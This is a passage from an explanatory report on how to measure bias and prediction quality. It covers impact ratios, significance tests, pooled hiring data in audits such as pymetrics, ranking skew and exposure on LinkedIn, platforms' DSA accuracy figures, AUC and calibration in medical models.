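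For the smaller firm, z is 0.52. For the larger firm it is 1.63, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 10% of the time (a p-value of 0.10). The larger firm's gap is better evidence of a real disparity, as Raghavan and Kim say, but it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The firm would have needed about 144 applicants of each sex for the same gap to be significant.

The sample needed to detect a disparity depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A selection-rate ratio of 0.67 becomes statistically significant with about 48 people per group if the rates are 60% and 40%, but it takes almost 1,900 if they are 3% and 2%. A very selective employer could therefore use a biased model for years before a test detected the problem.

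US courts tend to consider both the size of a gap and whether it could be due to chance. According to Raghavan and Kim, judges have relied on the chi-squared test and on Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, with significance levels of 10%, 5% or 1%. Appeals courts refused to treat a ratio of 0.8 as decisive in *Mems v. City of St. Paul*, where the sample was small, and in *Jones v. City of Boston*, where the ratio was above 0.8. A statistically significant gap obliges the employer to justify the practice, but doesn't settle the case.

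### Testing New York's "culture fit" example

Four of the seven race/ethnicity categories in the "culture fit" audit have ratios below 0.8. A chi-squared test can check whether the seven scoring rates differ by more than chance would explain.

The test compares the number of people above the median in each category with the number expected if every category had the same rate, 50%. A category of n people, k of whom score above the median, adds 4(k − n/2)² / n to the total. White applicants add 2.5, because 15 of 40 score above the median instead of the expected 20. Hispanic applicants add 2.3, because 18 of 28 score above it instead of the expected 14. Black applicants add nothing, because exactly half score above it.

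The total is 6.95. The test has six degrees of freedom because six of the seven rates can vary freely once the overall rate is fixed. Chance alone would give a total at least this large about 33% of the time, so the differences are not significant. The differences between men and women (p of about 0.2) and among the 14 combined categories (p of about 0.53) are not significant either, although one of those categories, Asian women, has a ratio of 0.33.

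An auditor could get a different answer by testing only the highest and lowest rates. The difference between Hispanic and White applicants looks significant, with a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03, but that p-value doesn't account for the auditor choosing this pair because it was the most extreme. Seven categories form 21 pairs and 14 form 91, so even a model that treats everyone alike will often produce a few pairs that seem to differ significantly.

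Even if all 168 people had the same chance of scoring above the median, at least one of the seven ratios would fall below 0.8 in almost every audit, partly because the city's method divides by the highest rate. The rule doesn't require a significance test. An employer who published a table like this would have to explain four low ratios, all of which chance could have produced.

### Why a clean result may mean little

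A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is fair, because the sample may be too small to reveal a real disparity. For example, a small sample might not show a significant difference even if the model selects 50% of men and 35% of women, a true impact ratio of 0.70.

| People in each group | Chance that the women's ratio is 0.8 or higher | Chance that the gap is not significant |
|---|---|---|
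| 30 | 33% | 79% |
| 100 | 22% | 42% |
| 400 | 6% | 1% |

With 30 people per group, the significance test misses the disparity about four times in five. It misses it more often than the four-fifths rule does because it requires stronger evidence to flag a difference, which is also why it produces fewer false alarms. An auditor needs more data to reduce both kinds of error.

Some medical researchers use equivalence tests to avoid treating a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none. An ordinary test assumes that two groups have equal rates unless the data give strong evidence against it, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the rates differ by more than a set margin, so the researcher needs enough data to reject that assumption. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning* applies the method to AI models in healthcare,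 using the four-fifths rule to guide the choice of margin.

Equivalence tests need large samples. Even if an auditor found that a model selected exactly half of each group, the audit would need about 110 people per group to rule out a true ratio below 0.8 at the 5% level. New York does not define "statistically significant bias audit", but the phrase could workably mean an audit with enough people to rule out a serious disparity. By that standard, the "culture fit" sample is far too small, since its largest race/ethnicity category has 40 people.

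In very large samples, by contrast, even small differences can be statistically significant. With 20,000 people per group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ significantly, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significant result can reflect a large sample as much as discriminatory behaviour. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the impact ratio because even minor gaps become significant with thousands of applicants.

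If regulators used statistical significance alone, a company with 200,000 applicants could fail because of a trivial gap while a small company with a much larger gap passed. Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap would keep the large company from failing over a trivial gap, but the small company's disparity would still go undetected.

### Which applicants belong in the sample

More data helps only if it describes the people the model will assess. Raghavan and Kim argue that a model passes or fails a test only on a particular dataset, not in general. A model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. Matching the sample to the population by sex and race isn't enough, because the applicants may still differ from the sample in education or work history, which the model may use to score them.

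Recruitment also changes the sample. Under the federal guidelines in the EEOC's regulations, a low ratio may not indicate adverse impact if a special programme has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. If an employer runs a campaign that doubles the number of women who apply, and many of the new applicants have less experience, the women's selection rate may fall even though the employer hires more women than before. If an employer's reputation discourages all but the strongest women from applying, their selection rate may look good.

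For some tools, it isn't clear who the applicants are. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a platform's profiles and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the auditor has to decide whose profiles to count. Suppose the software recommends six men and four women from a platform with 5,000 men and 5,000 women. If the auditor counts everyone on the platform, the women's impact ratio is 0.67. If the auditor counts only the 300 men and 100 women who have the required licence, the software selects 2% of the men and 4% of the women, and the men's ratio is 0.50.

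### Two ways that pooling jobs misleads

Pooling data from several jobs makes small samples larger, and New York's rule permits it, but pooling can also hide a disparity that exists in every job.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for each of two jobs. The employer selects 70% of the men and 50% of the women for the warehouse job, and 50% of the men and 70% of the women for the office job.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
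|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Office job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance (z is about 6.5 in each job), yet the pooled ratio is 1. The employer's preference for women in the office does not help a woman who wants the warehouse job.

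Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that exists in none of them. In the next example, one job is hard to get and the other is easy. The employer treats men and women identically in both, but most of the women apply for the hard one.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Less selective job | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 1.00 |
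| Both jobs pooled | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 0.47 |

The pooled ratio of 0.47 reflects which jobs people applied for. Pooling can even reverse the direction of a difference. If the employer selected 24% of the women for the selective job and 84% for the other, women would have higher selection rates than men in both jobs, but their pooled ratio would be only 0.53. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in every part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the combined data.

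The median rule for scores can make the problem worse. Suppose that all applicants for one job score above 60, all applicants for another score below 40, and the two jobs attract the same number of people. The pooled median lies between the two sets of scores, so all of the first job's applicants count as high scorers and none of the second's do. If 80% of women applied for the second job and 80% of men for the first, the women's ratio would be 0.25, even if men and women had identical scores within each job. An auditor could prevent this by converting each score to a rank among that job's applicants before pooling. The city's rule specifies the median of the full sample and doesn't mention such an adjustment.

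Adjusting for the job solves only one of the two problems. An auditor could calculate how many women the employer would have selected at each job's overall rate, then compare the total with the actual number. In the second example, both numbers are 320, which correctly indicates equal treatment. In the first, both are 600 because the disparities cancel out, so the auditor has to look at each job separately to find them.

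### Four million applications, one job at a time

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling jobs can hide. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games designed to measure traits such as altruism, risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

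For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 employees already in the role from randomly chosen profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended, as pymetrics did. Some clients divided the recommended applicants into finer tiers, but the researchers focused mainly on applicants below the cut-off, whom employers were unlikely to consider. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

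Across all the applications in the study, the models recommended 58.3% of those from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Averaging the study's results across positions instead gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, and pymetrics's own researchers had previously published pooled results that raised no concern.

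The researchers then analysed each position separately, because the Uniform Guidelines assess adverse impact by job. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

| Group | Recommended, all applications pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
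|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is needed because hundreds of tests at the 5% level can produce dozens of false alarms. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/772, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/772, and so on. On average, no more than about 5% of the remaining findings should be false alarms. The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common adverse impact was, but the uncorrected one may still matter to an enforcement agency, which can investigate any employer whose results meet the legal standard.

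Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, which was 25.87% of all their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The trade press article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions is 30.70%.

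The flagged positions received an average of almost 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with fewer than 170 for the other tested positions. This may be partly because the test finds gaps more easily in large samples. If so, some of the smaller positions probably had similar disparities that the test missed.

Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had an overall ratio of 0.81, just above the benchmark, although 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with overall ratios below 0.8, for Black applicants (0.65) and Asian applicants (0.79). Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the pattern was roughly like a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. These differences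 only partly cancelled out, since Black applicants still had the lowest pooled rate.

When applicants were grouped by both sex and race, 56 positions showed adverse impact against Black women after correction. Those positions had received 43.84% of all applications from Black women. Grouping by sex alone showed adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one.

Pymetrics had tried to prevent such disparities by removing bias from each model before a client used it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been built to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues' results therefore support Raghavan and Kim's warning that a model can pass a test for adverse impact on one dataset and fail it with real applicants.

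The main weakness of the study is missing data. About 60% of applicants didn't report their race, a problem that published audits share, and the researchers didn't try to guess it. They expect their figures to understate the total, because they missed affected applicants and left out positions with too few known cases. But if the people who reported their race scored differently from those who didn't, the rates could be wrong in either direction. The researchers also didn't know who would have done the jobs well or whom the employers hired, so the study can't show whether the disparities were justified. It also covers only one vendor, with an unusual kind of test.

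Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They note that New York's guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled and position-level ratios, and that its worked example seems to merge all the data. The city's calculations are a minimum, so an auditor may add results for each job, but the employer doesn't have to request them.

An employer who relies on a pooled audit also takes a legal risk, because a rejected applicant can challenge the results for one job. Bana thinks the legal risk falls on the employer and not the vendor, but the courts may not separate the two so clearly. Dunham reports that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about one of the largest vendors of hiring software, has allowed the plaintiffs to treat Workday as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

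### When a single job is too small to test

The best argument for pooling is that most jobs don't attract enough applicants to test separately. Even at pymetrics, whose average position drew 2,404 applications, the researchers could test only 772 of 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Of all applicants, 3.6% identified as Black and 14.2% as White, which would be about 86 and 342 people for an average position. If the models recommended 58.3% of those White applicants and recommended the Black applicants at four-fifths of that rate, z would be 1.95, just short of significance. An employer with 50 applicants for a job would have almost no chance of detecting such a gap.

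Federal guidelines have long accepted this argument, within limits. When the numbers for a selection procedure are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's text allows evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if others used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". Five years of applicants for one nursing job would qualify, and nursing applicants at several hospitals that use the same model and cut-off might too, but a pool of nursing and engineering applicants would not.

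New York's rule does not require employers that pool their records to hire for similar jobs. In one example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employment agency with only six months of records may join a pool whatever jobs the other employers fill.

One compromise is to pool only positions that use the same model. Pymetrics had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, about three positions per model, so this would give larger samples without mixing hundreds of unrelated jobs. The same model can still affect groups differently from one position to another when different people apply, so positions with enough applicants would also need separate results.

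Results for individual models are not hard to publish. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of personality-based hiring software, reports impact ratios for 208 models. Women had the lower rate in 124 models and men in 84. The average ratio for the disadvantaged sex was about 0.9 in both sets. Eleven models fell below 0.8, and eight of those disadvantaged women. Many of these differences would have cancelled out in a single pooled ratio.

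## Rankings: who appears near the top of the list

A recruiter who searches a database of profiles usually gets an ordered list and reads it from the top. The list has no cut-off score. The recruiter stops after finding enough good candidates or running out of time, so a candidate's chances depend on how far down the recruiter reads.

New York City's rule covers tools that rank people, but its calculation for scores does not account for how far down the list an employer reads. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results 2025* (2025), for example, covers a model from the software company Eightfold that scores how well candidates match a job and "may be used to rank" them. Because the calculation uses the median, it shows only who is in the top half of a ranked list.

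The figures in the table are averages over many lists, each combining 500 people from group A and 500 from group B. The groups' mean scores are 50 and 48, as before.

| Places the recruiter reads | From A | From B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| First 25 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| First 100 | 59 | 41 | 0.70 |
| First 500 | 270 | 230 | 0.85 |

The top half of the list splits 54 to 46 between the two groups, but the first ten places split about 6.3 to 3.7. The median rule would give a ratio of 0.85 (46/54), which is what a recruiter who reads 500 profiles would see.

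### Share, skew and exposure

Ranked by score, the ten applicants from the start of this report are two men, four women, a man, a woman and two men, so the women hold places 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

The simplest measure is a group's share of the first k places:

share at k = (members of the group in the first k places) / k.

This figure means little without the group's share of everyone on the list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, combined the two in a measure that they developed at LinkedIn:

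skew at k = ln(share at k / share the group should have).

The denominator is often the group's share of the whole pool. Skew is zero when the two shares match and negative when the group has too few places near the top.

Both measures treat the first and tenth places alike. Exposure instead gives each place a weight, w(R), for the attention that a candidate at rank R is likely to get:

exposure = (sum of w(R) for the group) / (sum of w(R) for everyone).

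A common choice is w(R) = 1/log₂(R + 1), which gives first place a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

| Places the recruiter reads | Women's share | Women's skew | Women's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 0% | Undefined | 0% |
| First 3 | 33% | −0.41 | 23% |
| First 5 | 60% | 0.18 | 45% |
| All 10 | 50% | 0 | 44% |

Women hold three of the first five places but get less than half of the attention, because men hold the top two. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) recommends skew when a recruiter treats everyone on the shortlist alike, and a position-weighted measure when the order affects later decisions.

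Other measures would give different results for the same ten people. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) lists pairwise fairness, which compares individuals from different groups, as an alternative to exposure. A woman ranks above a man in 14 of the 25 possible pairs, so the list favours women by that measure.

Readers also need to know which formula an auditor used. He and colleagues define skew as the difference between the two shares, so women's skew in the first three places would be −17 percentage points. Geyik and colleagues use the natural logarithm of the ratio between the shares, so a group with half its expected share has a skew of −0.69. Their worked example gives −0.3, the base-10 figure.

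Skew is closely related to the impact ratio. A group's share of the first k places divided by its share of the pool equals the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate for everyone. New York's impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For the first 100 places in the larger example, the first ratio is 0.83 for B and the impact ratio is 0.70, so an auditor who applied the 0.8 benchmark to both would pass the list on the first and flag it on the impact ratio.

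### The assumption behind exposure

Exposure depends on a guess about how recruiters read. If their attention falls off faster, with w(R) = 1/R, women's exposure on the list of ten drops from 44% to 37%.

Long lists are a bigger problem because an auditor who gives weight to places that nobody reads can make a ranking look more equal than it is. If an auditor applies the logarithmic weights to all 1,000 people in the larger example, the bottom half of the list still receives about 43% of the total weight, so B's exposure is about 49%, which looks almost equal. If the recruiter stops after 25 places, B's exposure is about 38%.

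### Chance in the first ten places

Short lists are small samples, so chance strongly affects who appears in them. If A and B had identical scores, B would still get three or fewer of the first ten places about 17% of the time. With the two-point gap, B gets five or more places about 29% of the time. One search is therefore weak evidence of whether a gap exists, but averaging about a dozen similar searches with fresh candidates would usually be enough to detect it.

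Even a balanced ranking can't always match the pool's proportions in its top places. If 40% of the pool is female, the first three places will show some skew, because they can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% female.

MinSkew, the skew of the worst-off group, is especially easy to misread. It can never be positive, since one group can only gain places if another loses them. If two groups of equal size appear in random order, the average MinSkew is about −0.19 for the first 25 places and −0.09 for the first 100. A negative average is therefore evidence of bias only if it is lower than chance would produce.

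LinkedIn's method requires the number of people from each group in the first k places to equal the group's share of the pool times k, rounded up or down. If half the pool is female, the first ten must include exactly five women. *FA\*IR* (2017) also requires fair representation in the first k places, for every k, but uses a statistical test that allows for chance. In the same example, such a test at a 10% significance level would accept three women in the first ten. Geyik and colleagues, who described LinkedIn's method, preferred proportional representation partly because it is easier to explain.

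### Two studies of LinkedIn

LinkedIn tested its method on hundreds of thousands of recruiters over three weeks in 2018. Half saw candidates in order of the model's scores, and the other half saw a list reordered to match the gender mix of the qualified pool. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew for the first 100 places rose from −0.259 to −0.011, which means the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its expected share to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly.

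In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran 78 searches from New York on a cheaper version of LinkedIn's recruiter product. They collected about 26,000 candidates and inferred gender mainly from first names. Their gender labels matched manual ones 95% of the time.

Women were under-represented in the first 25 places in almost all the searches for specific positions. The gap had nearly disappeared by about the 75th place. Averaged over 72 searches, MinSkew was −0.360 for the first 25 places and −0.213 for the first 100. Chance probably explains part of these figures, but it wouldn't put women at a disadvantage in nearly every search. The gap also remained after the researchers subtracted the skew that is unavoidable because a list can only include whole numbers of people.

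The median rule would miss a disparity of this kind in any list much longer than 150 people. The audit can't show why the disparity arose, and LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The researchers could see only candidates within three connections of the account's owner, and their labels for race were too unreliable to calculate skew.

Recruiters may return to a search over several days. Across repeated searches, women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places more often than men, by about 7 percentage points on average, which is another difference that results from a single day can't show.

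Skew also doesn't account for people who are never retrieved for ranking. LinkedIn first retrieves a pool of candidates and then ranks them, and both studies measured skew mainly against that pool. If women are 40% of qualified people but only 30% of those retrieved, a top 25 that is 30% female has almost no skew.

### Changing one detail in a résumé

Researchers can test a ranker without knowing anyone's real sex or race. They change a personal detail and check whether the candidate's rank changes. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 100 jobs in Singapore. For each job they wrote one neutral résumé without a name and 40 versions that differed only in languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models scored each version from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often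 each group got the top score for a job.

Because the qualifications were identical, all 41 résumés should have tied for first place and every group should have had a rate of 100%. Instead, the models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation before the score did not consistently help and made the disparities worse for some models. The measure counts a résumé one point below the best as a failure. That suits a recruiter who reads only the top of the list, but could exaggerate the effect when a recruiter interviews 20 people.

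*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) proposes three measures for such tests. The first is the overlap between the two versions of the top k, which is 9/11, or 0.82, if one of ten people changes. The second is the average number of places that candidates move, and the third is whether the moves favour one group. The average move can be misleading by itself. A fall from 3rd to 12th place and a fall from 503rd to 512th are both nine places, but only the first is likely to prevent someone from getting an interview.

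These measures can disagree in practice. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a ranker on five jobs and 100 invented candidates. They varied details such as sex, age, place of residence and disability. The shortlist stayed stable enough to pass for every variation, but the average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality both produced borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral résumés, which contained no demographic detail, so not every warning indicated bias.

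### From the list to the shortlist

A ranking's effect on people depends on how someone uses it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) therefore treats exposure and the handover to a human as separate points to audit. Recruiters may correct a skewed list or follow it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated biased AI and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

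Staff at Barcelona's public employment agency search a commercial platform, which ranks the results, and then choose a shortlist for the employer, so the effects of the two steps are hard to separate. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records of candidates paired with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76.

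Nobody could calculate a top-of-list statistic for this system. The agency did not record which search terms and filters staff used, although the available filters included sex and age, or which candidates the searches left out. The vendor did not disclose how the platform ranked people. The audit therefore can't show whether the gaps came from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates.

### Does any law require a top-of-list figure?

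None of the regimes compared earlier requires a statistic for the top of a list. The EU AI Act comes closest, because Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on the market. But He and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to do this, and that European law sets no uniform numerical threshold for discrimination.

Platforms have enough computing power to measure exposure by group. He et al. worked with InfoJobs, a large job platform, on software that calculates group statistics without revealing any individual's sensitive data to the company. In a trial, it processed 1.78 million applications for 8,429 job offers in about 46 minutes, and its measures included exposure by age and gender.

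The harder problem is choosing how far down the list to measure, because a vendor's clients differ in how far they read, just as they differ in the cut-offs they use. He and colleagues would base the shortlist size on the employer's practice and estimate the attention weights by observing how recruiters read. Many employers have no such observations, and a log of opened profiles would omit those the recruiter saw but skipped.

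A rule could instead fix several depths, such as the first 10, 25 and 100 places, and average the results over many searches. Geyik and colleagues suggest 25 for a search engine that shows 25 results per page. Fixed depths would be as arbitrary as the median, but much closer to the part of the list that recruiters read. An auditor would also have to report the length of the lists, since the first 10 places are the top 20% of a list of 50 but the top 0.2% of a list of 5,000.

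## Accuracy and AUC: one number for how well a score predicts

Unlike the impact ratio and skew, measures of prediction quality require data on outcomes, such as whether a post actually broke the rules or a patient fell ill. Platforms and hospitals can often check these outcomes afterwards, but employers rarely can.

### How a poor classifier reaches 99.2%

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 uploaded posts break a platform's rules. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, flags 10,000 posts.

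| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Follows the rules | 4,000 | 986,000 | 990,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, here 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags, also 60%. Doctors call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, here 992,000 of 1,000,000, or 99.2%.

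A system that never flags anything would be right about the 990,000 harmless posts, so its accuracy would be 99.0%. The classifier wrongly flags 4,000 harmless posts and misses 4,000 rule-breaking ones, so its accuracy is 99.2%, only 0.2 points higher.

Accuracy can also be highest at the wrong cut-off. The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and rule-breaking posts follow two bell curves of equal width.

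| Cut-off | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 27,800 | 29% | 80% | 97.8% |
| Medium | 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 99.2% |
| Strict | 4,000 | 88% | 35% | 99.3% |
| Never flags | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 99.0% |

The strict cut-off has the highest accuracy, although it misses almost two thirds of the rule-breaking posts. The loose cut-off catches the most but is less accurate than flagging nothing. This is because accuracy gives a missed post and a wrongly flagged one equal weight, and there are 99 times as many harmless posts as rule-breaking ones.

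### What platforms report

To meet the Digital Services Act's accuracy requirement, platforms fill in a template with their "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" (*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026). The first reports in this common format were due in late February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

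Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms gave for the second half of 2025. The last column below is a calculation from the other three. If a platform measured all three on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules must have been

(1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

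The bottom line is the number of errors, both misses and wrong flags, for each rule-breaking item.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
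| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

Facebook's systems miss 48% of rule-breaking content, yet their accuracy rounds to 100%. YouTube's systems miss nearly all rule-breaking content, and their accuracy of 98.9% is almost exactly what YouTube would get by removing nothing.

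X's and YouTube's accuracy figures are nearly the same but aren't comparable. About three quarters of the items in X's calculation seem to have broken the rules, so a system that never flagged anything would have been right only about 25% of the time. X probably measured its classifier on posts already singled out as suspicious, while YouTube's figure looks more like one for ordinary uploads.

Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures can't describe the same set of items. At the reported precision and recall, for every 1,000 rule-breaking items the system would catch 950, miss 50 and wrongly flag about 61 other items. Accuracy would be at least 950 out of 1,061, or about 90%, even if the sample contained nothing else, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have measured accuracy on different data, or averaged the figures in different ways.

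The template's wording is part of the problem. Recall depends on content that the system did not remove, so the phrase "recall for automatically removed content" leaves platforms to decide which missed posts to count. YouTube may have treated everything that human reviewers caught as content the automated system missed. Trujillo and colleagues don't establish the reason, but they question whether YouTube's figures for ads and users' content are comparable.

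The required breakdown by language matters because a classifier can work well in English and badly in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

Despite these faults, precision and recall are more useful than the counts that platforms used to publish. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta acted on 66.6 million items under its nudity rules, about twice as many as in the previous quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts, but nobody outside the company can work out how many, because many people never appeal.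 Precision would measure this directly. Davy expected routine reports to keep omitting it. The new template does require precision, but only for automated systems, and platforms have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it.

### AUC

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Unlike precision, recall and accuracy, it does not depend on a cut-off. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

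Suppose that, of the ten applicants from the start of this report, those who scored 45, 58, 63 and 75 would do the job well and the other six would not. That makes 24 pairs of one good and one poor candidate. The candidates with 58, 63 and 75 outscore all six poor ones, and the candidate with 45 outscores three of them, so the good candidate scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs. The AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

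The curve in AUC plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags, with one point for each possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and most of that range can be irrelevant. In the moderation example, the medium cut-off has a false positive rate of 0.4%. At a rate of 10%, the platform would remove 99,000 harmless posts to catch at most 10,000 bad ones. No platform would do that, yet rates above 10% make up 90% of the range that AUC averages over.

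If the scores follow bell curves, the classifier in the example has a high AUC of 0.98, even though 40% of its flags are wrong. A second classifier could have the same AUC and do much worse. If it gave the rule-breaking posts scores that were half as spread out, with an average that kept the AUC at 0.98, a cut-off that wrongly flagged the same 4,000 posts would catch only 24% of the rule-breaking ones, with a precision of 37%.

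AUC also stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, while precision falls. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violence, gives figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70. If half of the people assessed go on to be violent, about 70% of the model's high-risk labels are correct. If 10% do, about 25% are correct, and if 3% do, about 10% are. A court can't tell from the AUC alone in a validation study which of these cases applies.

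### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a vendor halves every predicted risk, the AUC doesn't change. But if a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 18% to 9% no longer gets treatment.

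*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing its predictions by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the reduced predictions would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

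The model's real predictions were also too low. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, it had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours, so its accuracy was 79%.

Accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell when the researchers corrected the predictions. The corrected predictions were higher, which put more women above the cut-off, so the model found more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a flagged benign tumour equal weight, but a 10% cut-off makes sense only if failing to operate on a cancer is about nine times as harmful as operating unnecessarily. By that standard, a model can become more useful while its accuracy falls.

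### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

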